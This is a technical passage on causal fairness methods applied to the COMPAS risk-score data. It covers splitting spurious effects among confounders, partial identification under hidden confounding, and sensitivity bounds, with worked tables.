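A ruling may accept some confounders and reject others. In another hypothetical case from Plečko and Bareinboim, a judge rules that a risk score may use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. They report an indirect effect of 5.3 points and a spurious effect of 4.3 points. Neither number is enough to apply the ruling, because each combines permitted and forbidden variables.

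Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, show how to split the spurious effect. They start from the difference between observing A = a and setting A to a:

$$P(y\mid a)-P(y\mid do(a))$$

Learning that a defendant is white changes what we expect their age and sex to be, whereas setting their race to white does not. The method adds an intermediate step, in which learning the defendant's race changes our expectations about age but not about sex. With C<sub>1</sub> for sex and C<sub>2</sub> for age, the probability of the outcome in this step is

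$$Q(y\mid a)=\sum_{c_1,c_2}P(c_1)\,P(c_2\mid c_1,a)\,P(y\mid a,c_1,c_2)$$

The difference between P(y | a) and Q(y | a) is the share due to sex. The difference between Q(y | a) and P(y | do(a)) is the share due to age.

For white defendants in the COMPAS data, the total spurious effect is −2.6 points (± 0.4), which means their rate is that much lower than it would be if they had the same mix of ages and sexes as all defendants. Age accounts for −2.2 points and sex for −0.4. Under the judge's ruling, a fair predictor would have to remove only the part due to sex, so about 85% of the effect could stay.

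The split depends on the order of the confounders. In one of the paper's examples, two yes-or-no confounders have equally strong effects on A and equally strong effects on Y, but the first also makes the second more likely. For people with A = 1, the total spurious effect is 0.24, of which 0.138 goes to the first confounder and 0.102 to the second. The first gets more because its share includes its influence on the second. The shares can be computed from the data only if the order puts causes before their effects. Age and sex do not cause each other, so either could come first, and the two orders could give different shares.

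Deciding whether to allow a confounder can require knowing why it is associated with A. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a firm that hires accountants according to a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older applicants do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female applicants are younger on average. Each effect is about 14 points, so men and women are equally likely to get the job. The firm might reasonably count the effect of age as acceptable if women leave because they prefer other careers, but perhaps not if they leave because of hostile workplaces. The data on age, sex and test results could be the same in both cases.

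### When the confounder is hidden

The estimates so far assume that age and sex are the only confounders of race and reoffending. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* drops this assumption and calculates a range for each effect. It generates many complete causal models that fit both the data and a causal graph, allowing for hidden variables. The range contains the middle 95% of the effects in these models. The hidden variables can take any form in reality, but a finite number of values is enough to represent them. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values can reproduce any distribution of the data together with the effect of interest.

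The COMPAS analysis defines a high score as more than 5 out of 10 and compares African-American defendants with all others, defendants over 30 with younger ones, and men with women. The table gives the results in percentage points, with signs again chosen so that the parts add up.

| Attribute | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
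| Age | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The range for race is narrow because the graph, produced by a causal discovery algorithm combined with some background assumptions, has no directed path from race to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must equal the whole gap. The range of about 4 points reflects only the limited amount of data. For age, where all three effects are possible, the data do not determine whether the spurious effect is positive or negative.

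According to this graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, despite a 25-point gap. In the earlier table, about 14 of the 17.5 points were effects of race. The two analyses define the groups differently, but they disagree mainly about which causal arrows to draw. Plečko and Bareinboim let race affect criminal records because of bias in policing, while *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* explains the association between race and records by hidden common causes. Both explanations can fit the same data. An auditor who accepts the graph with hidden common causes could declare the score counterfactually fair without measuring any effect of race.

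The paper does not regard the score as fair, because it argues that a spurious effect should count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output and some of the variables behind the effect are unknown. However, it also describes the 25-point effect as the rise in a person's chance of a high score had that person been African-American. This conflicts with the paper's own graph, where changing someone's race does not change their score, so the 25 points are only a difference between two groups of people.

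The ranges are not absolute limits either because, as with FairPFN, when causal models fit the data equally well, the method gives more weight to those it generates more often. The paper suggests approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest generated values.

An analyst can assume that hidden confounding exists but is limited in strength. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024) do this in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. They derive bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for a given limit, and train a neural network to keep the worst-case effects within those bounds small. Their tests include a case study on predicting prison sentences.

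A small calculation shows how much such a limit can help. Suppose half of all defendants belong to group 1, and 40% of that group reoffend. What share of all defendants would reoffend if everyone belonged to group 1?

| Assumption about hidden confounding | Share who would reoffend |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Knowing the hidden factor at most doubles or halves the odds of being in group 1 | 30% to 55% |
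| Any strength | 20% to 70% |

The analyst has to justify the limit in the second row from outside the data. One way is to ask whether a hidden factor could plausibly be more strongly associated with race than recorded confounders such as age are.
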